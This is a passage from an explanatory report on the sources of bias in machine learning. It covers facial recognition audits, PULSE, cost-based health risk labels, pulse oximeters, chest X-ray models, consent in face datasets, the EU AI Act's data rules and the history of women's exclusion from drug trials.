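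Buolamwini replied point by point, as Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs a check for bias, and that police can use gender classification to narrow a search. She also argued that software can be confident and wrong, that customers may keep using old versions, and that many never change the default settings. Her last point got some support from a spokesperson for an Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition, who said the office did not set or use a confidence threshold.

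She also pointed out that Amazon had not said enough about its test photographs for anyone to judge the result. In April 2019 a group of researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, published a letter defending her and Raji. As DevClass reports, they argued that ethnicity cannot stand in for skin type in such tests. An "African American" group, for example, includes people with a wide range of skin tones, so a high error rate for the darkest-skinned women could be missed in the group's average.

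Amazon was right that tests of gender classification cannot show how often Rekognition would have matched an innocent person to a mugshot. But this did not show that its recognition software was free of the problem. O'Brien reports that the letter's signatories argued that bias in one system is a reason for concern about the other. US government tests published later in 2019 found gaps between groups in many companies' recognition software. Amazon's test of gender classification and the audit used different versions of the software and different photographs, so their disagreement remains unresolved.

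The error rates in both tables are out of date. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii had replaced the versions tested in 2017 by the time of the second audit, and Amazon updated Rekognition in November 2018. In June 2020, during protests over racial inequality in the United States, IBM shut down its facial recognition service and left the market. Amazon said it would suspend police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress passed a law regulating the technology.

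## The view that labels, measurements and modelling choices matter more

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a blurred picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a photo-sharpening program from Duke University, and got back the face of a white man. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020), PULSE searches for an invented face that would match the blurred picture if it were blurred too. It does not recover lost detail. StyleGAN, an image generator that Nvidia researchers had trained on photographs from Flickr, produces the invented faces.

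Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that StyleGAN had been trained mostly on photographs of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of "Gender Shades" and at the time a co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) quotes both posts.

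LeCun's position was narrower than his first post suggested. In later posts, reproduced in the online magazine The Gradient, he denied having said that data was the only cause of bias and listed four others: a model's features, its architecture, the objective it is trained to meet, and the way people deploy it. But he maintained that data had caused the fault in PULSE and was the main source of bias in modern systems, which learn their own features from raw images. Gebru's objection was partly about society, and neither diverse data nor a better algorithm would answer that part of it. Synced reports that she said in a tutorial that month that many people had understood the need for diverse datasets and stopped there, ignoring "social and structural problems".

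### One dataset, several algorithms

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) suggest in *PULSE* that the bias could have several sources. StyleGAN might rarely produce faces of people of colour, the rule that keeps the search among realistic faces might exclude them, or the search might fail to find them. There was some early evidence that the search mattered. The artist Mario Klingemann told The Verge that he had obtained more non-white faces from the same StyleGAN and the same picture of Obama by starting the search from different random points.

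Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, show how an algorithm can exaggerate a skew. Suppose 80% of the pictures are of dogs and 20% are of cats, and even the most cat-like blur is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that such a blur shows a dog is then

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

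A program that always gives the likeliest answer will therefore reconstruct every cat as a dog. Posterior sampling instead picks an answer at random in proportion to its probability, so it would return a cat for a third of these blurs.

They tested both approaches with a generator trained on 20% cats. When reconstructing pictures that had been shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs and 10 of 500 dogs into cats. Posterior sampling got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. With the same training data, the change of algorithm cut the error rate for cats from 81% to 56% but raised it for dogs from 2% to 12%. Total errors rose from 111 to 129. The gap narrowed but did not close, because posterior sampling made a similar number of errors on each group and there were far fewer cats. When the training set was half cats and half dogs, posterior sampling had similar error rates for both.

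Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, ran a similar comparison on human faces. They trained five sharpening methods on two sets of photographs, one more than 80% white and the other roughly balanced across seven racial categories. The table gives the share of test faces whose apparent race changed, according to a classifier.

| Method | Mostly white training set | Balanced training set |
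|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel with fairness changes | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

Balanced data helped every method, but the improvement ranged from 2 percentage points to 32. The balanced set was also more than four times as large, which may account for some of the improvement. On the mostly white set, the choice of method made a difference of 35 points.

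LeCun was right that the data influenced which faces PULSE produced. Given blurred images that contained no information about race, PULSE produced almost only white faces after training on the mostly white set. After training on the balanced set, it produced no white faces, but its output was still heavily skewed, with nearly all the faces falling into two categories, "Southeast Asian" and "Latino Hispanic".

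### Design choices that hurt rare groups

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021) that a model does more than reflect the bias in its training data, because some design choices amplify it. Changing those choices can reduce harm at less expense than collecting comprehensive new data.

One of Hooker's examples is the length of training. A model tends to learn common patterns first and rare ones later. Developers often stop training once overall accuracy levels off, when the model may still be improving on a small group.

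Her other main example is differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training set. The usual method caps each example's influence on the parameters and then adds random noise. A common pattern survives because thousands of examples push the parameters in the same direction, but a pattern that appears in only a few examples can disappear in the noise. If a hospital uses the technique to protect its patients, its model may therefore lose accuracy mainly for the smallest groups.

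Both effects depend on some group or pattern being rare, so they do not show that representation is unimportant. But they mean that two teams with the same data can end up with gaps of different sizes. Hooker also points out that resampling or reweighting a dataset requires developers to know in advance which attributes matter and to have reliable records of them.

Suresh and Guttag instead object that LeCun's remark, which they do not call false, treats data as a fixed object, separate from the process that produced it. In medicine, that process includes deciding what to record as the right answer.

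### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-documented case of a bad label comes from American hospitals. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that selects patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses and more appointments, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. At the hospital studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically for this help.

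At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

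Adding Black patients to the training set would not have removed this error. More examples help a model predict its label, but the label here was cost, which the program already predicted about equally well for both races. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Extra records would have contained the same pattern of lower spending on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

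Changing the label helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, varying only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
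| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, to 26.7%. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that wants to save money. The 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the simulated 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

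The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. With the same patients and inputs, a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the manufacturer's measure of the bias by 84%. The new label is still imperfect, because a chronic condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe their remedy as changing the data, "specifically, the labels". LeCun's remark can therefore cover this case if "data" includes labels, but the advice to collect examples from more kinds of people does not address it.

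### Oxygen readings and skin colour

A measuring device can also work less well on some people. A pulse oximeter, a clip worn on the finger, estimates how much of the haemoglobin in the blood is carrying oxygen by shining red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than haemoglobin without it, so the ratio of the two signals indicates the oxygen level. The device uses only the part of each signal that rises and falls with the pulse, to isolate the blood in the arteries.

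Oximeters tend to read too high in people with darker skin, even though skin absorbs a steady amount of light, which should in theory cancel out. One proposed explanation is that each lamp emits a range of wavelengths, and melanin, the pigment in skin, blocks some more than others. This changes the colour of the light that reaches the blood, and so changes the ratio the oximeter calculates.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with tests of arterial blood taken within minutes of them. At the University of Michigan's hospital, when the oximeter showed an oxygen level of 92% to 96%, which doctors usually consider acceptable, the true level was below 88% for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second set of data from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study used the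 race in patients' records and did not measure skin colour, so its results don't show how the error changes with skin tone.

The error enters a patient's record as an ordinary number and can then mislead a model in two ways. If the reading is an input, a model that warns of deterioration will underestimate the danger to a patient whose oxygen level reads 94% but is really 87%. More records from Black patients might help, provided that the label is reliable and the model has some way to tell which readings are too high. If the reading determines the label, more records will not help. If a hospital labelled everyone with a reading of 92% or more as having enough oxygen, then at the Michigan rates about 117 of every 1,000 Black patients with readings of 92% to 96% would be dangerously mislabelled. Treatment records have the same problem, because a patient whose low oxygen goes unnoticed may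 not be treated.

The way manufacturers calibrate oximeters gives the first view some support. Volunteers breathe low-oxygen air while researchers sample their arterial blood, and the manufacturer fits a curve that converts the light ratio into an oxygen level. In 2013, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for tests on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. This medical reference data therefore includes too few dark-skinned people, much like collections of skin-disease photographs.

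But balancing the volunteers would not remove the error if the device still used one curve for everybody. It would reduce the error for one group and increase it for the other, as with the single threshold in the hypothetical blood test. To remove the error, the device would have to correct for skin tone or be unaffected by it. A larger and more varied test would at least reveal the problem before the device went on sale.

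In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on oximeters for medical use that moved in this direction. It proposed testing each device on at least 150 people, at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone bands, and comparing its accuracy across skin tones. The draft did not cover oximeters sold for sport and general wellness. Even final FDA guidance is a recommendation, so manufacturers may propose other ways to show that a device is accurate.

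### Labels from doctors' reports

A model trained on doctors' conclusions may also learn their mistakes. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained models on more than 700,000 chest X-rays from three public collections, with labels taken from radiologists' reports. They measured how often a model classified a patient as healthy when the label did not.

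In a large collection from a Boston hospital, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Rates were even higher for some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-rays a doctor reads first, these patients would wait longer. Nearly half the patients in the collection were women, so a shortage of women probably does not explain their result, though experiments that vary the share of women in the training set are a better test.

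The models also produced fewer false alarms for most of the groups in which they missed more disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were biased towards classifying patients in these groups as healthy, and not just less accurate for them.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* that unreliable labels and different rates of disease could distort comparisons of underdiagnosis between groups. For example, suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 80% or 20%, these risks are correct for both groups, and the model diagnoses patients whose risk is above 50%. It will miss a larger share of the sick patients in the group where the disease is rarer, because a larger share of them were given a risk of 20%.

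| Group | Patients at 80% risk | Patients at 20% risk | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 8 of 56 (14%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| B | 20 | 80 | 16 of 32 (50%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The model misses far more of the sick people in group B and raises fewer false alarms there, although its risk estimates are equally correct for both groups. The groups differ only in that fewer people in group B are at high risk. The gap in errors may still justify a different threshold, because the missed patients in group B are just as sick, but it is not evidence that the model learned prejudice from its labels.

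Unreliable labels are a deeper problem, because the same radiologists' reports supply both the training labels and the answers used to test the model. Suppose 100 patients in some group are sick and radiologists missed 20 of them. A model that repeats all 20 misses will get a perfect score, while a model that catches ten of them will appear to have raised ten false alarms. The study therefore measured disagreement with radiologists' reports, and could not show how many of the radiologists' mistakes the models repeated. That would require a more reliable diagnosis for each patient, such as one from a later scan or a biopsy.

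### Groups that nobody recorded

All these comparisons divide patients by recorded attributes. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, asked whether those divisions matter most to a model. They trained and tested a model for detecting enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays from a collection with unusually detailed records.

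The model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by the records, such as sex, race, age, other illnesses and the angle of the X-ray. An algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups by visual similarity and by the model's predictions. Across these groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, and the share of enlarged hearts that the model found ranged from 10% to 98%.

Sex and race explained little about the new groups, which were more closely linked to the angle of the X-ray and to tubes or other devices in the picture. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note a similar problem in images of collapsed lungs. Some show a chest drain, which is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model can learn to rely on the drain. A dataset with the right proportions of men and women, or of Black and white patients, can still have gaps of this kind. Developers often lack even basic records. Bissoto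 and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices came with information on patients' race or ethnicity.

The widest gap is partly a result of the method. Because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups, it could group together images that the model had nearly all classified as showing an enlarged heart. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model detected 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly classified only 2% of the patients without one. Such a group is a useful warning to a hospital, but it does not correspond to any known type of patient. In a more informative group, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall.

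The results for the recorded groups are also relevant to the dispute about missed disease. The model detected 60% of Black patients' enlarged hearts and 43% of white patients', and raised more false alarms for Black patients. The Boston data showed the opposite pattern, though for a different diagnosis. The published figures imply that roughly a fifth of Black patients' images and a seventh of white patients' were labelled "enlarged heart", so the direction of the gap fits Bernhardt and colleagues' argument about disease rates.

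Bissoto and colleagues also tried to improve the model using one of the worst-performing groups they had discovered, which contained many patients with pacemakers. They retrained the model with a method that focuses on whichever group it performs worst on. For patients with pacemakers, the average of the model's accuracy on sick patients and its accuracy on healthy patients rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images were labelled for whether the patient had a pacemaker, so an improvement of this size could be due to chance.

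## The view that inclusion in the data is the wrong goal

Some critics of facial recognition reject the assumption that people are better off when a system works well on them. Those who blame missing examples and those who blame labels or modelling choices both make that assumption. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), Nabil Hassein, a software developer, describes hearing Buolamwini talk about the white mask she wore so that software would detect her face. He sympathised with her, but asked who would gain from systems that could reliably identify Black people.

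### When better recognition does more harm

Hassein wants to abolish the police and prisons, and he thinks police would benefit most from more inclusive data. He cites Georgetown University research that found police face databases cover half of American adults. He notes that Baltimore's police used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray, a Black man, died of injuries he suffered in police custody. He thinks whoever controls a technology will improve it for their own purposes. His example is colour film, which manufacturers first tuned to light skin. He says it improved mainly because furniture makers and chocolate sellers wanted dark tones to show up in pictures of their products.

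In a hypothetical case, police have photographs of 1,000 people at a peaceful protest, all from a group that is rare in the training set of their facial recognition software. The developer then adds many more faces from that group to the training set.

| Result of the search | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right person named | 600 | 950 |
| Wrong person named | 50 | 10 |
| Nobody named | 350 | 40 |

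The new version is more accurate by every measure. But if the police question everyone the software matches, they will question 960 people instead of 650, and nearly all the additional people did nothing but attend a protest. Most people would welcome the same change if the photographs showed suspects in violent robberies. Which case is more typical depends on whom the police search for and what they do with a match, which error rates don't measure.

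Several other critics share Hassein's conclusion. Malkia Cyril, an activist quoted in MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*, accepts that these systems misidentify Black and brown faces more often, but says that improving the accuracy of such an invasive system should not be the goal. The Daily Beast's opinion essay *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way* asks why Black people should "fight to make our faces more legible" to a system designed to police them. Williams argues in *Fitting the description* that researchers must first ask whether some systems should be developed at all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, supports a ban on government use of face recognition and argues that greater accuracy would not remove the threat to privacy and free speech.

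The weakest part of Hassein's essay is his suggestion that Black people might gain "some temporary advantages" from being hard to recognise. Software that does badly on a group may miss the person police are looking for, but it may also identify the wrong person, and false matches have already led American police to arrest innocent people. In the table, the old version hides 350 people and puts 50 others under suspicion.

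Hassein's main proposal, to forbid police to use the technology, does not depend on this advantage. A ban would prevent both wrongful matches and correct but unwanted ones. Police would also lose whatever help face searches give in solving crimes, and that loss matters a great deal to most legislators, though little to someone who wants to abolish the police. Campaigners for a ban take a risk if they rely mainly on error rates, because a company can respond by releasing a more accurate product.

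The argument is much weaker outside surveillance. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, only the owner is worse off. Similarly, a patient with dark skin gains nothing from a skin cancer model that does not work on dark skin.

### People for whom no answer is right

Some errors would remain no matter how many examples a developer collected. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial services that analyse faces or label images, and tested five of them on Instagram photographs whose owners had stated their own gender. The face analysis services did consistently worse on transgender people, and none could classify anyone as non-binary.

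If a classifier offers only "male" and "female", more photographs of transgender men might reduce its errors on them, because one of its labels is correct for them. Neither label is correct for a non-binary person, so its error rate for non-binary people is 100% however much training data it has. In Rolf and colleagues' formula for a group's error, all of this error belongs to δ, the part that more data cannot reduce.

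A third gender label would make a right answer possible, but a photograph does not show how people identify. The model could learn only which haircuts, clothes and make-up were common among the non-binary people in its training set, and would misclassify everyone who dressed differently.

In University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), Scheuerman warned that a mismatch between the gender assigned by the software and the one on a person's documents could cause trouble at airport security. Two systems classified his own gender differently. He and his co-authors would like companies to drop gender classification and instead describe what is visible, with labels such as "long hair" or "make-up".

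Gender labels would still be useful for testing under their proposal. An auditor who wants to know whether a system fails women more often has to know which test subjects are women, and can ask them. The objection is to software that guesses people's gender, and it has less force against face recognition, which needs no gender labels.

### IBM's million faces

Collecting more faces can harm the people it is meant to help. In January 2019, less than a year after "Gender Shades", IBM released a dataset of about a million photographs to help researchers make face recognition fairer. Michele Merler and colleagues at IBM took the pictures from YFCC-100M, a collection of 100 million items from the photo-sharing site Flickr (*Diversity in Faces*, 2019). They chose it for its size and because many of its photographs had Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work without paying. They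 acknowledged that Flickr's users were unrepresentative.

IBM then annotated the faces using ten coding schemes, including pose, skin colour and the distances between parts of the face. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), most of the labelling was automatic, and both software and human workers inferred people's age and gender from their appearance. The dataset was meant to reduce bias, but it relied on the kind of guess that Scheuerman and colleagues criticise.

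Fortune's *Millions of Flickr photos were scraped to train facial recognition software* (2019), following an investigation by NBC News, reports that IBM had not asked the photographers or the people in the pictures for express consent. A Creative Commons licence comes from the copyright holder, usually the photographer, so it does not show that the people in a picture agreed to have their faces measured. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, found that "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" were among the ten most common tags in a sample of the photographs. He also found that IBM had not credited the photographers, though many of the licences required it.

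IBM replied that it wanted to make facial recognition more accurate and that the dataset was for research, not commercial use, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). It also said it would remove photographs on request.

In 2020 Illinois residents used the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act to sue IBM and four companies that they said had obtained the dataset: Amazon, FaceFirst, Google and Microsoft. The claim against IBM sought $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces litigation means for biometric technologies* describes the results. The cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement. Amazon and Microsoft won without a trial, because the events had not taken place mainly in Illinois. The judges also rejected a claim that the two companies had profited unfairly,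 since their staff had not used the dataset for its intended purpose of training or improving face recognition.

Google's case lasted longer. A court dismissed it in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint and Google got only part of the amended version dismissed, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* reported in October 2025 that the two sides had settled on undisclosed terms. None of these cases resolved whether a company that aims to reduce bias may measure people's faces without asking them.

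### Google's $5 face scans

Google did ask people for scans of their faces, but workers on the project alleged that its contractors deceived the people they approached. Google wanted varied faces for the Pixel 4 phone's face-unlock feature, and hired workers through the staffing agency Randstad to collect the scans. In July 2019 technology websites reported that people in the street were being offered $5 gift cards for face scans.

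That October the New York Daily News published allegations from some of the workers. According to Vice's *Google is investigating why it trained facial recognition on dark-skinned homeless people*, the workers said teams had lied about the purpose of the scans and had targeted homeless people in Atlanta, students, and people attending the BET Awards in Los Angeles. Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces* (2019) adds that homeless people were allegedly chosen because they were unlikely to understand what they were agreeing to or to talk to the media.

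Fortune's report attributes the instruction to Google managers, but The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* cites an unnamed person who said that Randstad had sent the contractors to focus on Black homeless people. Two Google executives wrote to colleagues that the goal was a secure feature that worked "across different skin tones and face shapes". The city of Atlanta demanded an explanation. Google opened an investigation and suspended the programme, according to The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4's facial recognition* (2019).

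Improving face recognition on phones was easier to defend than improving police surveillance, since owners with dark skin benefit from a phone that recognises them. But when a dataset lacks a particular group, members of that group have to supply the missing data. If they are also poor, a small payment can persuade them to sign a form they have not understood.

### Collecting faces with consent

Companies can collect varied faces more carefully than this. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a benchmark that a team led by Sony AI built for testing models. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants signed consent forms that explained how others would use their images, and most submitted pictures of themselves.

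The companies that recruited participants had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time the task took, and the median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that minimum. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony AI has promised to replace withdrawn images where it can. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, then checked every picture by hand. Participants reported their own ancestry and pronouns, so nobody had to guess their race or gender.

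FHIBE covers people whom other collections mostly leave out, but it does not represent the world's population proportionally. About 45% of its images come from Africa and 4% from Europe. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test.

Xiang and colleagues used it to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture. The groups that models did worst on more often included people aged 50 or over, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern depended on the model. One face detector did worst on men of African ancestry with fairly light skin, while another did best on women of African ancestry with the same skin type.

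Three face verification models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". The analysis linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles among them. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a developer could make a model less sensitive to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more faces from particular groups, which can further expose people who are already heavily watched. They did not test the hairstyle explanation by retraining the models, so it remains plausible but unproven.

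They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It often got people's gender wrong when their hair did not fit the stereotype, as with long-haired men. This result supports Scheuerman and colleagues' doubts about reading gender from a face.

### Why a test set cannot replace a training set

A test set can be small because it only has to measure errors. If a model fails on 10% of 400 people from some group, its true error rate for that group is probably within about three percentage points of that. "Gender Shades" exposed large gaps with only 1,270 faces. Training a model to handle the variation among faces takes many more examples. Cherepanova and colleagues used 70,000 photographs in each training set, nearly seven times as many as FHIBE contains, and commercial developers use far larger collections. Training a model on FHIBE would also make it an unreliable test of that model,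 because the model would already have been fitted to the same images.

Even for testing, FHIBE has few images per group once its users combine attributes. Sorting its photographs by age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin type gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. In a group of nine, one mistake changes the error rate by 11 percentage points.

Cost is the main obstacle to building a larger collection. The team bought 28,703 photographs for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, but kept only 36% of them, which raises the price to about $30 per usable image. At that rate, a consented collection as large as Diversity in Faces would cost about $30 million. These figures exclude about $450,000 for legal work, quality checks and a data platform, as well as the time of 25 staff who worked on the project at various points over two to three years.

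The safeguards caused much of the waste. The team discarded 5,855 images for problems with consent or copyright forms, and 3,848 because the person submitting them might not have been the person in the picture. The recruiting companies offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that this encouraged fraud. The team checked 400 of the remaining participants by hand and removed 14 after finding pictures of them online.

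The right to withdraw is also harder to honour for training data than for benchmark data. Sony AI can delete a photograph from a benchmark and test the next model without it. If a model has already been trained on the photograph, the photograph's effect remains unless the developer retrains the model or finds another way to undo it.

FHIBE does not resolve Hassein's objection. Its participants agreed to help find bias, but a developer could use even a carefully collected benchmark to improve a surveillance product that searches police photos of people who never gave consent.

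### Representation in European law

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data for "high-risk" systems, which include many biometric systems and medical devices. It sets no quotas, but developers must also look for gaps and likely biases in their data and take appropriate measures against them. The article covers labelling and the assumptions developers make about what their data measure, so it applies to problems such as using the cost of patients' care to measure their need for it.

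The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including certain biometric systems. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duty will apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission may also limit requirements for these products, including those of Article 10, where the existing rules protect people at least as well.

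Article 10 regulates how a system is built but does not address whether it should be built. Article 5 comes closer to the critics' view because it bans some practices outright. The Omnibus added a ban on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Training such a system on a more representative set of bodies would not make it acceptable.

Checking for bias can conflict with privacy law. To find out whether a model fails Black patients more often, a developer has to know which patients are Black. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats racial origin and health as special categories of data, which organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. (Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing men with women is legally simpler.)

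The Omnibus moved Article 10's exception for detecting and correcting bias to a new Article 4a and extended it to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. It does not oblige them to look for bias. The Commission had proposed allowing such processing where "necessary", but Parliament and the Council insisted on "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The exception already applies so that developers can prepare before the duty begins.

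The exception lets a developer use special categories of data only if it cannot correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The developer must not give other parties access to the special-category data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. These rules limit leaks and misuse, but an independent auditor could not rely on the exception to obtain the developer's records, and the developer might have to collect new data to test a later version. Shared research benchmarks like FHIBE need another legal basis, such as consent.

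In December 2024, an international group of researchers, clinicians and patients published the STANDING Together recommendations, a voluntary standard for health data. Under the standard, those who assemble a dataset should record which groups it contains, which it lacks and how it defines categories such as ethnicity. Those who use the data should check results for groups at risk of harm and report the limits they find. The recommendations assume that every dataset has limitations and treat a failure to report them as a warning sign.

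Publishing such details can also expose people, particularly those in small groups. Xiang and colleagues asked FHIBE's participants about disability and pregnancy but released only the totals. This protects the participants but prevents outsiders from using the benchmark to test whether a model does worse on disabled or pregnant people.

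## How far is medical data male, and do models inherit it?

Men may be the majority both in the patient records used to train a medical model and in the older reference data used to make the diagnoses in those records.

### The 70 kg man and the 1977 guideline

The *Report of the Task Group on Reference Man* (International Commission on Radiological Protection, 1975) described a standard adult for calculating radiation doses, a white man aged 20 to 30 who weighed 70 kg, was 170 cm tall and lived as people do in Western Europe or North America. The calculation requires a body of known size because the dose to an organ is the energy it absorbs divided by its mass. In 2002 the commission published reference values for both sexes, including weights of 73 kg for men and 60 kg for women.

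Body size affects drug doses too. A tablet that suits a 70 kg man gives a 55 kg woman about 27% more of the drug per kilogram of body weight, before accounting for any difference in how quickly their bodies break it down.

According to FDA's *Executive Summary--Gender Studies in Product Development*, a 1977 guideline recommended keeping women who could become pregnant out of phase 1 and early phase 2 drug trials, which gave companies a reason to test new drugs on men first. Phase 1 trials look at safety and dose, usually in a small number of healthy volunteers, and phase 2 trials look for an effect in patients. The guideline allowed these women to join once researchers had tested the drug's effects on reproduction and had some evidence that it worked. Women with life-threatening diseases were exempt.

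The guideline followed the discovery that the drugs thalidomide and DES had harmed children whose mothers took them during pregnancy. Early trials often began before researchers had finished the animal tests that might reveal such a danger, and they offered participants no clear medical benefit to weigh against the risk.

The guideline left later trials open to women of "childbearing potential" and did not apply to women past menopause. Some later accounts make it sound broader. The US government's Office on Women's Health, for example, says that it banned most women of childbearing potential from clinical research studies. Women's health groups did argue, however, that the guideline discouraged companies from including women even in later trials, and some feared that it kept out women with life-threatening diseases, despite the exemption for them.

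Researchers also had reasons other than pregnancy for studying one sex. The Institute of Medicine's *Women and Health Research* (1994) summarises psychologists' reasons for single-sex studies. Of the psychologists, 56% gave reasons related to variation in people's responses, 28% gave practical reasons such as the cost of a larger sample, and 15% gave reasons such as a lack of interest in sex differences.

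### The reversal in 1993

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, began requiring researchers to include women in 1986, but government investigators later found that the agency had no way to measure whether the policy was working. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, that finding and a controversy over an aspirin study were among the events that led Congress to act.

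The *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act* (1993) made the policy law. It requires the NIH to ensure that women take part in each clinical research project it supports, with some exceptions. Phase 3 trials must include enough women for a valid analysis of whether a treatment works differently for them. Researchers may not cite cost as a reason for leaving women out.

Six weeks later the FDA withdrew its 1977 recommendation. It said that ethics boards, researchers and patients should have more say in whether women joined a trial and how to avoid exposing a fetus (FDA, 1993). It also asked companies to look for differences between men and women in their results. Unlike the Act, the new guideline was only a recommendation, and it set no quotas.

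Some clinical studies continued to exclude women. The Feminist Majority Foundation's *Medical Tests Must Include Women, FDA Says* reports that a quarter of 4,000 clinical studies over a later three-year period excluded women solely because of the risk of pregnancy. FDA's *Evaluation of Sex Differences in Clinical Investigations* (2025) still described the 1993 guideline as current policy. In a draft replacement, open for comment until April 2025, the FDA asks companies to enrol men and women in numbers that reflect how common a disease is in each sex.

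### How many women took part in trials

Even in the 1990s, some officials thought the claim of exclusion was exaggerated. In its 1993 announcement, the FDA said that companies had generally included both sexes. David Kessler, then the agency's commissioner, said in the FDA's *Charge to the Workshop* that women's share of trial participants generally reflected how common the condition was among women.

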